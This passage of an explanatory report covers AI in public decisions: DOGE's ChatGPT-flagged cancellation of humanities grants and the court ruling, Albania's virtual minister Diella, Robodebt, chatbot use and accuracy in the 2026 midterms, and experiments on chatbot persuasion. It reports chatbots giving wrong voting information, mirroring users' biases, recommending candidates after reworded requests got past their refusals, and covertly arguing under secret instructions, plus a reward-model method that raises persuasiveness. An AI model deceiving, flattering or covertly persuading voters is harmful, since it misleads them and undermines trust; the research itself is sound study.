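One sentence in a prompt had become the policy for more than a thousand projects, which is partly why McMahon let the recipients sue as a group. She found that they were challenging "a single, top-down policy" and that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct, because any grant with the label was marked for cancellation.

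### How much difference ChatGPT made

DOGE might have cancelled most of these grants without ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed they were wasteful because the Biden administration had awarded them. DOGE cancelled every grant ChatGPT had flagged and all but about 40 of the unflagged ones. Many of those that survived were archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington.

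The totals imply that ChatGPT answered yes for more than 700 of the 1,162 grants. If those grants would otherwise have had the same one in ten chance of being kept, its answers changed the outcome for perhaps 70 of them. The real effect could be larger, because NEH's own staff had found no problem with any of the 1,162, and without ChatGPT's explanations DOGE would have had little basis for overruling them.

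### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. She found that they punished people for their viewpoints, which violates the First Amendment, and that they discriminated by race, religion, sex and other characteristics. She also found that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. McMahon rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint, and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

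McMahon's ruling does not stop agencies from using AI to review grants. DOGE would probably have lost even if Fox had filled in the spreadsheet by hand, because the criteria and the lack of authority would have been the same. McMahon declined to rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the case leaves open whether a one-line explanation from a chatbot could satisfy the *State Farm* test of reasoned decision-making.

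She ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to Middle Tennessee State University's case summary, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The dispute is now before a federal appeals court in New York, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

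Other courts may see the legal question differently. In November 2026, appeal judges in Chicago seemed doubtful that similar cuts to an Illinois charity's education grants amounted to viewpoint discrimination, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*. The same month, the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over research grants at the University of California, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*, but such a refusal sets no precedent.

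Without the lawsuit, the recipients would probably never have learned about the prompt. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to. The evidence became public in March 2026, eleven months after the letters went out, according to the timeline in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*. Until then, recipients had to plan without that evidence, and some had already taken unpaid leave or turned down other work because their grants required them to work full time on their projects.

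### How screening could change what people study

Applicants who expect this kind of screening may change their proposals, and the easiest thing to change is the wording. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that promised an "inclusive" exhibition in its description, and a museum could delete that word next time. Now that the prompt is public, applicants can also run their drafts through ChatGPT and reword them until it answers no. Neither change would do the public much harm.

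It would be worse if researchers changed their subjects. Suppose a historian wants to write about boarding schools for Native American children but writes about railways instead, because she expects the government to cancel her grant halfway through. The public loses the first book without knowing it, and nobody can count it as a rejection because NEH never received the proposal.

A vague funding rule can deter more applicants than a strict one. If an agency announces that it will not fund diversity training, a scholar of Roman law knows she can still apply. She can't be sure once an AI model has labeled an edition of Roman laws with an undefined term. Cautious applicants may then avoid any subject that might cause trouble.

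McMahon listed this chilling effect among the harms but gave no figures for it, and there is still no good evidence of how many people changed their plans. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of the policy. In May 2025, DOGE announced that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". That was enough to put off many applicants, who did not yet know about the use of ChatGPT. A researcher could compare the subjects of applications before and after April 2025, and again after March 2026, when the prompt became public, but changes in NEH's programmes and staff could explain some of the difference.

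### The case for automation and Albania's AI minister

Awarding public money without AI also has serious faults. Reviewers may favour their friends, mark harshly at the end of a long day or take bribes. Software can apply the same rule to a stranger and to a minister's cousin, and there is less reason to bribe an official who cannot change its decision. Software can also leave better evidence. Fox's spreadsheet contained a question and an answer for each grant, so the court had much more to examine than if he had skimmed the list himself and relied on his memory.

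Albania's government has made a similar case for using AI in procurement, the purchase of goods and services with public money. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an official news item from the Media and Information Agency, economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj says AI should automate the process, reduce costs and increase transparency. She also presents technology as a way to prevent corruption.

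Albania's best-known project is Diella, a chatbot that began as an assistant for people using online public services. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister and promised it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders. The country's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

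Diella probably has no legal power of its own. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained accountable for it. There is little sign that Diella has chosen the winner of any tender. More than a year after Rama's announcement, Ibrahimaj was still saying that AI would be used in public procurement starting that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (October 2026).

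Diella's visible work has been closer to public relations. Diella presented a plan for centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, which is to join Diella in the new system.

The agency that built Diella has come under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), the journalist Katerina Sula calls the virtual minister a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle money. The investigation does not prove that this was Diella's purpose, and the allegations concern the people who ran tenders, not any decision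 by the chatbot.

Even a working system would remove only some opportunities for bribery. Suppose a town wants to buy ten buses and an AI scores the bids. A corrupt official can no longer raise one company's score, but he can still write the requirements so that only that company's bus qualifies. The wrong company would win even though the AI scored the bids correctly. A bribe could also go to whoever controls the AI's prompt, and that person could influence every tender the AI scores.

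### Robodebt, an error without AI

Applying a rule consistently can do harm when the rule is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits using a simple calculation and no AI. The software divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency.

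The calculation worked only for people with steady incomes. Suppose a student received benefits for 13 fortnights while she had no job, then stopped claiming and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. She reported everything correctly. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and count A$1,000 as income in every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits. It would then calculate a debt, and she would have to find old payslips to prove she didn't owe it.

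The software repeated this mistake across the country, so it harmed far more people than an official's error in a single file would have. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Manual checks by officials might have caught many of the errors, but the scheme had removed most of those checks to save money.

The government took years to correct the problem. According to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. The government conceded the point in court in November 2019 and announced refunds in 2020. The commission reported in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

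The dispute over the humanities grants moved through the courts faster. McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations after less than four months and ruled against them after thirteen. The recipients had well-funded organisations behind them. They could also easily see that they had a common problem, because they had all received nearly the same letter in the same week. A welfare claimant with a single debt notice was more likely to think she had made a mistake.

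Both errors would have been easy to find in advance. Australian officials could have compared the averaged incomes of a few hundred people with their payslips. Fox could have asked NEH's specialists to judge 50 of the grants without seeing ChatGPT's answers. Either agency could also have sent people the specific reason for its decision and given them time to reply before taking any money away.

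## Voters who asked chatbots for advice in the 2026 US midterms

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. Before voting, some people asked a chatbot about the candidates. A chatbot answers voters directly, so no official sees the answer before they do.

### How many people asked

The best figure for actual use comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults, or roughly 20 million people, were using chatbots for election information in mid-October.

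*AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026) reports Pew's finding that 11% of adults under 50 and 4% of older adults used chatbots for election information. Of these users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere and 65% looked up candidates' backgrounds. Only 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide, and the same share asked about practical matters such as registration and polling places.

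More people had said they were likely to use chatbots when the polling firm Change Research questioned 1,892 people in May, weighted to represent registered voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15% were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, including 21% of voters under 35 and 8% of those over 65. Another 58% said they were very unlikely to. The two polls asked different questions of different populations, so the gap between this 15% and Pew's 8% does not show that half of these voters changed their minds. Some people may also have asked a chatbot after Pew finished surveying.

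General use of chatbots is much higher. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found in February that about half of adults used them and about four in ten used them to search for information. The second figure includes searches on any topic, such as recipes. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That question was broader than Pew's because it covered AI in general, not only chatbots.

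People also see AI answers without choosing to ask an AI. In the Change Research poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above its results. A month after the vote, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reported that 77% of adults see such summaries at least sometimes. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many were about the election.

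Politics seems to be a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025. Users mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. These users had agreed to release their conversations or had shared them publicly, so they may not be typical. The data also end before the midterm campaign.

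Chatbot use by even 8% of voters could matter in a close race. In a race with 200,000 voters, that would be 16,000 people. If 800 of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 1,600 votes. But switches in opposite directions would cancel out, and experiments are needed to test whether chatbots change votes at all.

### Refusals that gave way

The main chatbots are supposed to avoid taking sides. Anthropic says its chatbot, Claude, should help users "reach their own conclusions" and treat different viewpoints with equal depth. *'Who should I vote for?'*, a New York Times story that ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are trained to avoid political questions that could expose biases.

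The story describes how Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined. She then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and it linked to voter guides and described each race. Taylor wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member.

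Taylor had supplied the values herself, so the advice was not simply Claude's political opinion. But it also depended on a forecast of whether Bass would finish in the top two and advance to the general election. Claude's advice made sense if Bass was in danger of missing out, but if her place was safe, a vote for Raman would have done more to keep Pratt out. Bass and Raman both advanced.

Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, had a similar experience with ChatGPT. It resisted when he asked which candidate was the most libertarian, but suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor after he told it to rely on voting records.

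Journalists who tested chatbots also found them recommending candidates, as McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Four of the five chatbots NPR tested listed candidates to vote for when pushed, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the report, which also covered a study of chatbots' accuracy.

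For the BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, reporters in Wales posed as three fictional voters and asked six chatbots about the Welsh parliament election. Some chatbots refused at first, but all six eventually recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters.

A chatbot's refusal to recommend a candidate doesn't protect voters much if it depends on how the question is worded. It mostly affects people who accept the first answer, since those who know how to rephrase the question get a recommendation. A consistent rule would be easier to defend, such as always comparing the candidates on the issues a voter names and never recommending one.

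### Tests of accuracy

Several groups tested whether chatbots gave voters correct information, and their error rates range from zero to more than a third.

The lowest error rates come from States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. It used basic questions, such as how to register and who was running for governor, and checked the answers against official state websites. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the study found no errors in 402 answers about three states. The second round used more kinds of question and fewer states, so comparing the two rounds doesn't precisely measure progress.

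Accurate answers can still omit important information. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time. It mentioned a state's official election website in only 39.4% of all its answers.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, set a harder test in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group. They chose ten states partly because the rules there had changed or were in dispute, and consulted election officials about what voters ask. In English, 29% of the answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a complete and accurate answer 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 61% for Meta's Muse Spark. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election.

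The ISD researchers asked each question only once and mostly used the models through APIs, which may lack the safeguards of the public apps, so their ranking of the models is only a rough guide. The gap between English and Spanish is more convincing, because every model did worse in Spanish. Overall, 71% of English answers were complete and accurate, compared with 55% of Spanish ones.

In the largest test, Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's voting answers was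 wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan, who ran the test, found that ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. The chatbots didn't name an address's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*). Overall, they gave the right district about 41% of the time. A voter given the wrong district may research candidates who aren't on her ballot.

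Forum AI tested four chatbots on news topics and found the highest error rate. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but an answer can fail on bias or sources without containing a factual error.

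| Test | Published or conducted | What it asked about | Wrong or outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February 2026 | Basic questions in three states | 0% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten difficult states | 12% |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | How to vote, in close races | 13.9% |
| Schaul and Duncan | October 2026 | Congressional district, when named | 22% |
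| Forum AI | May 2026 | Elections in the news | Nearly 36% |

These figures do not show that chatbots got worse during the year. Thousands of websites give the date of the general election, but matching a street address to a district requires a detailed map. The type of question and the choice of chatbot probably matter more to a voter than any average figure.

### How answers can favour a candidate without anyone intending it

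Chatbots usually search the web before they answer an election question, which favors candidates who appear more often online. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that the tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. Suppose one school board candidate gives interviews every week and another spends her evenings knocking on doors. A chatbot can describe the first candidate's views in detail but may have only one line about the second, so she seems to have few ideas.

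Campaigns know this and have started publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw from, such as bullet points. Others may also be supplying chatbots with text. The Washington Post traced many of the errors in its voter guides to websites that seemed to have been made partly with AI.

The wording of a question can also change which sources a chatbot cites. Innovating for the Public Good asked some questions that repeated common attacks on Democratic candidates. On those questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets' share grew, but only to 8.3%. A voter who asks about an attack advert may therefore get an answer based on different sources than one who asks about the same candidate's policies.

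Chatbots put some candidates at a disadvantage by leaving them out of answers. At least nine people had declared for governor of Arizona when States United ran its test, and every written answer about that race left someone out. States United calls this a structural limitation, but it also recommends connecting chatbots to official filing records, which would remove much of the problem. Finn, Bell and colleagues found that AI also tends to skew its answers about elections towards national politics.

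**Framing** can also favour a candidate. David Rand, who studies political persuasion at Cornell University, warns that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. AlgorithmWatch found the same sycophancy in briefings for politicians. Such mirroring may strengthen a voter's existing preference, and so help different candidates with different voters.

News events can change how chatbots describe candidates to all users. Fortune (2025) describes a study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 presidential election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, the models associated Biden less with almost every adjective except "incompetent". They associated Harris more with "charismatic" and "compassionate", and Donald Trump more with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers did not claim that the change of candidate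 caused these shifts.

The clearest example of a tilt in voting advice comes from the Netherlands, where the data protection authority gave four chatbots the profiles of invented voters before the October 2025 parliamentary election. In 56% of cases, the chatbots' first recommendation was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, even though many of the profiles matched other parties. The tilt need not have been deliberate. The two parties were prominent opponents, and a model trained on a lot of text about both may treat them as the obvious representatives of right and left.

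### Changes that reach every user at once

A company can change its chatbot's refusal rules, preferred sources, system prompt or underlying model, and users may not notice. A newspaper's endorsement, by contrast, is public, and readers can compare it with last year's.

Google made such a change around 2 February 2026, while States United was testing its AI. The AI began to answer many election questions with a list of links instead of a summary. The summaries had averaged 224.5 words, while the new replies contained nine words besides the links. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned an official state election website, but none of the new replies did, because they had no summary text. Other kinds of question still seemed to get summaries.

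States United asked Google's AI the reason for the change, and it listed better accuracy and making search "more monetizable". This is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model usually has no information about its maker's business decisions. The change may have helped some voters, since a list of links can't give a wrong deadline.

In October, the AI products in the larger study began citing social media much less often, especially Instagram. They had previously cited campaign websites slightly less than social media, but those websites became about two and a half times as common. A candidate who had built her campaign around Instagram could have lost much of her presence in chatbot answers just weeks before the vote.

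A reasonable instruction could have a large effect too. Suppose a company wants shorter answers and tells its chatbot to leave out candidates who poll below 5%. Those candidates would disappear from its answers in every state on the same day. The tests above produced no evidence that a company had deliberately favoured a candidate, but most of them measured accuracy and would have missed a subtle preference. To find one, researchers would have to ask the same questions regularly and compare how the answers treat each candidate.

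Central control also lets companies improve their chatbots quickly. Claude shows a banner that directs people with election questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner is separate from the generated answer, so errors in the answer don't affect it. States United wants every AI company to include a link to the voter's official state election website, which each company could do with a single decision.

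### Help with obscure local races

Many American ballots list dozens of contests, and some voters know nothing about most of the candidates. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor alone. He gave Claude his ballot and described his values, narrowed the choice to two and finished in under half an hour. He called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done". Rikki Powers in Baltimore said he had spent about 20 hours researching his previous vote and one hour this time, including checking some of Claude's links.

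These are a few satisfied users, who may feel better informed than they are. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 57% of people who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. But Velez points out that few voters would otherwise spend hours in a county clerk's office. Someone without a chatbot might skip the school board race or choose a familiar surname.

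Chatbots can also correct rumours. The ISD researchers asked six models leading questions about topics such as noncitizen voting and voting machine tampering. The models usually rejected the false claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. This is encouraging because checking claims was one of the most common reasons people gave Pew for using a chatbot.

Voters most need help with local races, but a chatbot may find the least to read about them. Rand dealt with this before a school board election by uploading an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asking which candidates best matched his values. The chatbot could then use every speaker's own words, whether or not the local paper had written about them. Rand showed his choices to friends who knew more about local politics, and they agreed with his reasoning.

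## What experiments show about chatbots and political views

Researchers test whether chatbots change people's political views by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and comparing their opinions afterwards, because tests of accuracy can't show this. Most researchers have used *survey experiments*, in which they recruit people online, have them talk to a chatbot about politics and question them straight away. In a *field experiment*, researchers vary one thing in people's ordinary lives. The main field experiment, from November 2026, found a far smaller effect than the survey experiments had.

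### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported survey experiments from three national elections. In the American experiment, about two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot instructed to argue for Harris or for Trump, and gave the chatbot what the participant had written. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with the chatbot, which took about eight minutes, and rated their preference again.

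*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, in conversations about policy, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. The larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The effects were bigger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew so much about the candidates, especially Trump. A smaller experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among 99 strong opponents, a chatbot that argued for the proposal raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control chatbot. If people are easier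 to persuade on unfamiliar subjects, chatbots may matter more in a school board race than in a presidential election.

Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect came from citing facts and evidence. In Canada, people who had talked to opposing chatbots ended up 10.0 points apart, but only 4.2 points apart when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. In Poland, the gap shrank from 9.9 points to 2.2. The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more false claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate.

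People may be more guarded with a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them, so participants' expectations matter. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. But the study's supplement shows that the researchers told the Americans the AI was neutral and explained its real instructions only afterwards. The American result may therefore be better evidence of how a secretly biased chatbot affects people than the press release suggests.

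More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues compared how far each person had moved right after the conversation with how much of that shift was left, and estimated that about a third remained.

A simpler comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gave a weaker result. About a quarter of the original difference in candidate preference remained, and it was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers' simulations suggest that this comparison often misses a real effect once most of it has faded. Some of the effect probably lasted, but it is hard to tell how much.

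### What made chatbots more persuasive

A companion study appeared in the journal *Science* at the same time. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a fixed position, and participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the effects of several changes:

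| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message it wrote | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.43 |

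Tailoring messages with personal data had the smallest effect in the table, although many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in the later training OpenAI gave them. The study did not examine why the newer version was more persuasive, and OpenAI may not have intended this. But the result shows that a vendor can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive with an update that most users would not notice.

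The second model in the table is a *reward model*, which the researchers trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small free model, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many small free models can run on a laptop, so a campaign or a foreign state could build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's permission.

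More persuasive chatbots were usually less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

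The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts runs out of true ones. He also points out that accurate claims can mislead by omission, as they can in a minister's briefing.

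The same ability can correct false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Waldron describes a related study in which this worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests the arguments, rather than a special trust in machines, persuaded them.

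### How AI models compare with adverts and with each other

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven of the most capable models of 2025 in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured the change in the share of people who took the side the chatbot argued for, rather than an average shift on a scale.

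In the first experiment, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the lower fees by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, which typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections. It shows that a conversation can raise support more than a short advert, but it doesn't show that AI argues better than people do.

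To compare how persuasive AI and people are, researchers need both to argue in the same format. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. But the experts could only type, so the result may not apply to people persuading face to face, such as canvassers or friends.

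The second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, had these results, in percentage points:

| Model | Overall | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude came first and Grok last overall, as in the first experiment. The overall figures are uncertain by several points, so chance could explain the order of models with similar results. The instructions given to a model mattered as much as which company made it. Telling models to emphasise facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, which contradicts the *Science* study's simple rule that more facts persuade better. GPT-5 did best when it could choose its own approach, and it then often urged people to act, for example by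 calling their representative. All four models now have successors, which may rank differently.

The models almost never refused to take sides. In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues found only one conversation in which Claude discussed both sides instead of arguing for one. Chatbots hesitated when voters asked them for a recommendation during the midterms, but in this study the researchers wrote the instructions, as a company or campaign would if it built its own chatbot on one of these models. A chatbot's reluctance to advise users is therefore little protection against whoever controls the system prompt.

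### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure a political conversation took place. A company that wanted to influence its users would have to wait for them to bring up politics or have its chatbot do so. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. These insertions were easy to notice, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

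Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it in place of ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing tasks such as planning trips.

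In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion** (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- **No persuasion** (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instructions.
- **One open argument** (632 people): the chatbot had no such instructions for eight weeks, but in the final survey another chatbot openly argued against the person's view on basic income.

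The chatbot had secret instructions to bring up basic income only when the conversation was already about a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose basic income because most Americans don't have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in everyday conversations about money. Participants were paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

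Even so, the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, and after five weeks it had done so with only a third of the hidden persuasion group. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, and 44% had had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side. The mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation. On average, a participant read very roughly 120 words about basic income in eight weeks, compared with about 212 in the single open argument.

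In the final survey, which 2,566 people completed, hidden persuasion had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The open argument had moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points.

Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question about a basic income of $1,500 a month as if it were a referendum. Hidden persuasion moved the result by 1 percentage point, while the open argument moved it by 21.

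### What the field experiment could have missed

The effect of hidden persuasion was small, but the data don't show that it was zero. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The interval for the imaginary referendum is wider, from a shift of 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

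An experiment can also easily miss an effect that is small compared with the random variation in its data. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On the referendum question, this experiment had that chance only for effects of about 3.4 points or more, so it could easily have missed a 2-point shift, which could decide a close referendum if most voters used the chatbot. On the full three-question measure, which is more precise, it could reliably detect effects as small as about 0.045 standard deviations.

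The experiment also could not show whether the effect would last or grow. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no clear sign that the effect grew with repeated mentions.

A determined company might have a larger effect. It could train its model to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, instead of only changing the instructions. It could also have the chatbot favour certain sources on every political subject. But Velez and colleagues paid people to use the chatbot, steered them towards economic topics and chose an issue on which opinions were easy to change, which made some things easier than they would be for a company. They would expect an even smaller effect in a prominent election.

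People would also be more likely to notice stronger persuasion. Participants in the hidden persuasion group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they used it about as much as the others during the experiment, so a company might not lose many customers straight away. Regular tests by outsiders could also reveal such hidden instructions.

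### Why the surveys and the field experiment disagree

Velez and colleagues measured both kinds of persuasion in the same population, so differences between countries or years can't explain the gap. They also ruled out a weak chatbot as the explanation by showing in a separate survey experiment that both of its models strongly moved opinions on basic income.

A pilot test on the same service a few weeks earlier helps separate the possible reasons. The researchers secretly told the chatbot either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The argument was still hidden, but everyone had a reason to discuss the subject.

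| Test | Topic | Did researchers make people discuss it? | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | Basic income | No | 0.034 |
| Hidden persuasion in the pilot | Social media | Yes | 0.168 |
| One open argument | Basic income | Yes | 0.36 |

The pilot is only a rough guide because the topics and comparison groups differ, but it suggests that the chatbot could still persuade people when the persuasion was hidden. Hidden persuasion worked about five times as well when people were discussing the subject. In the pilot, the effect was still 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine.

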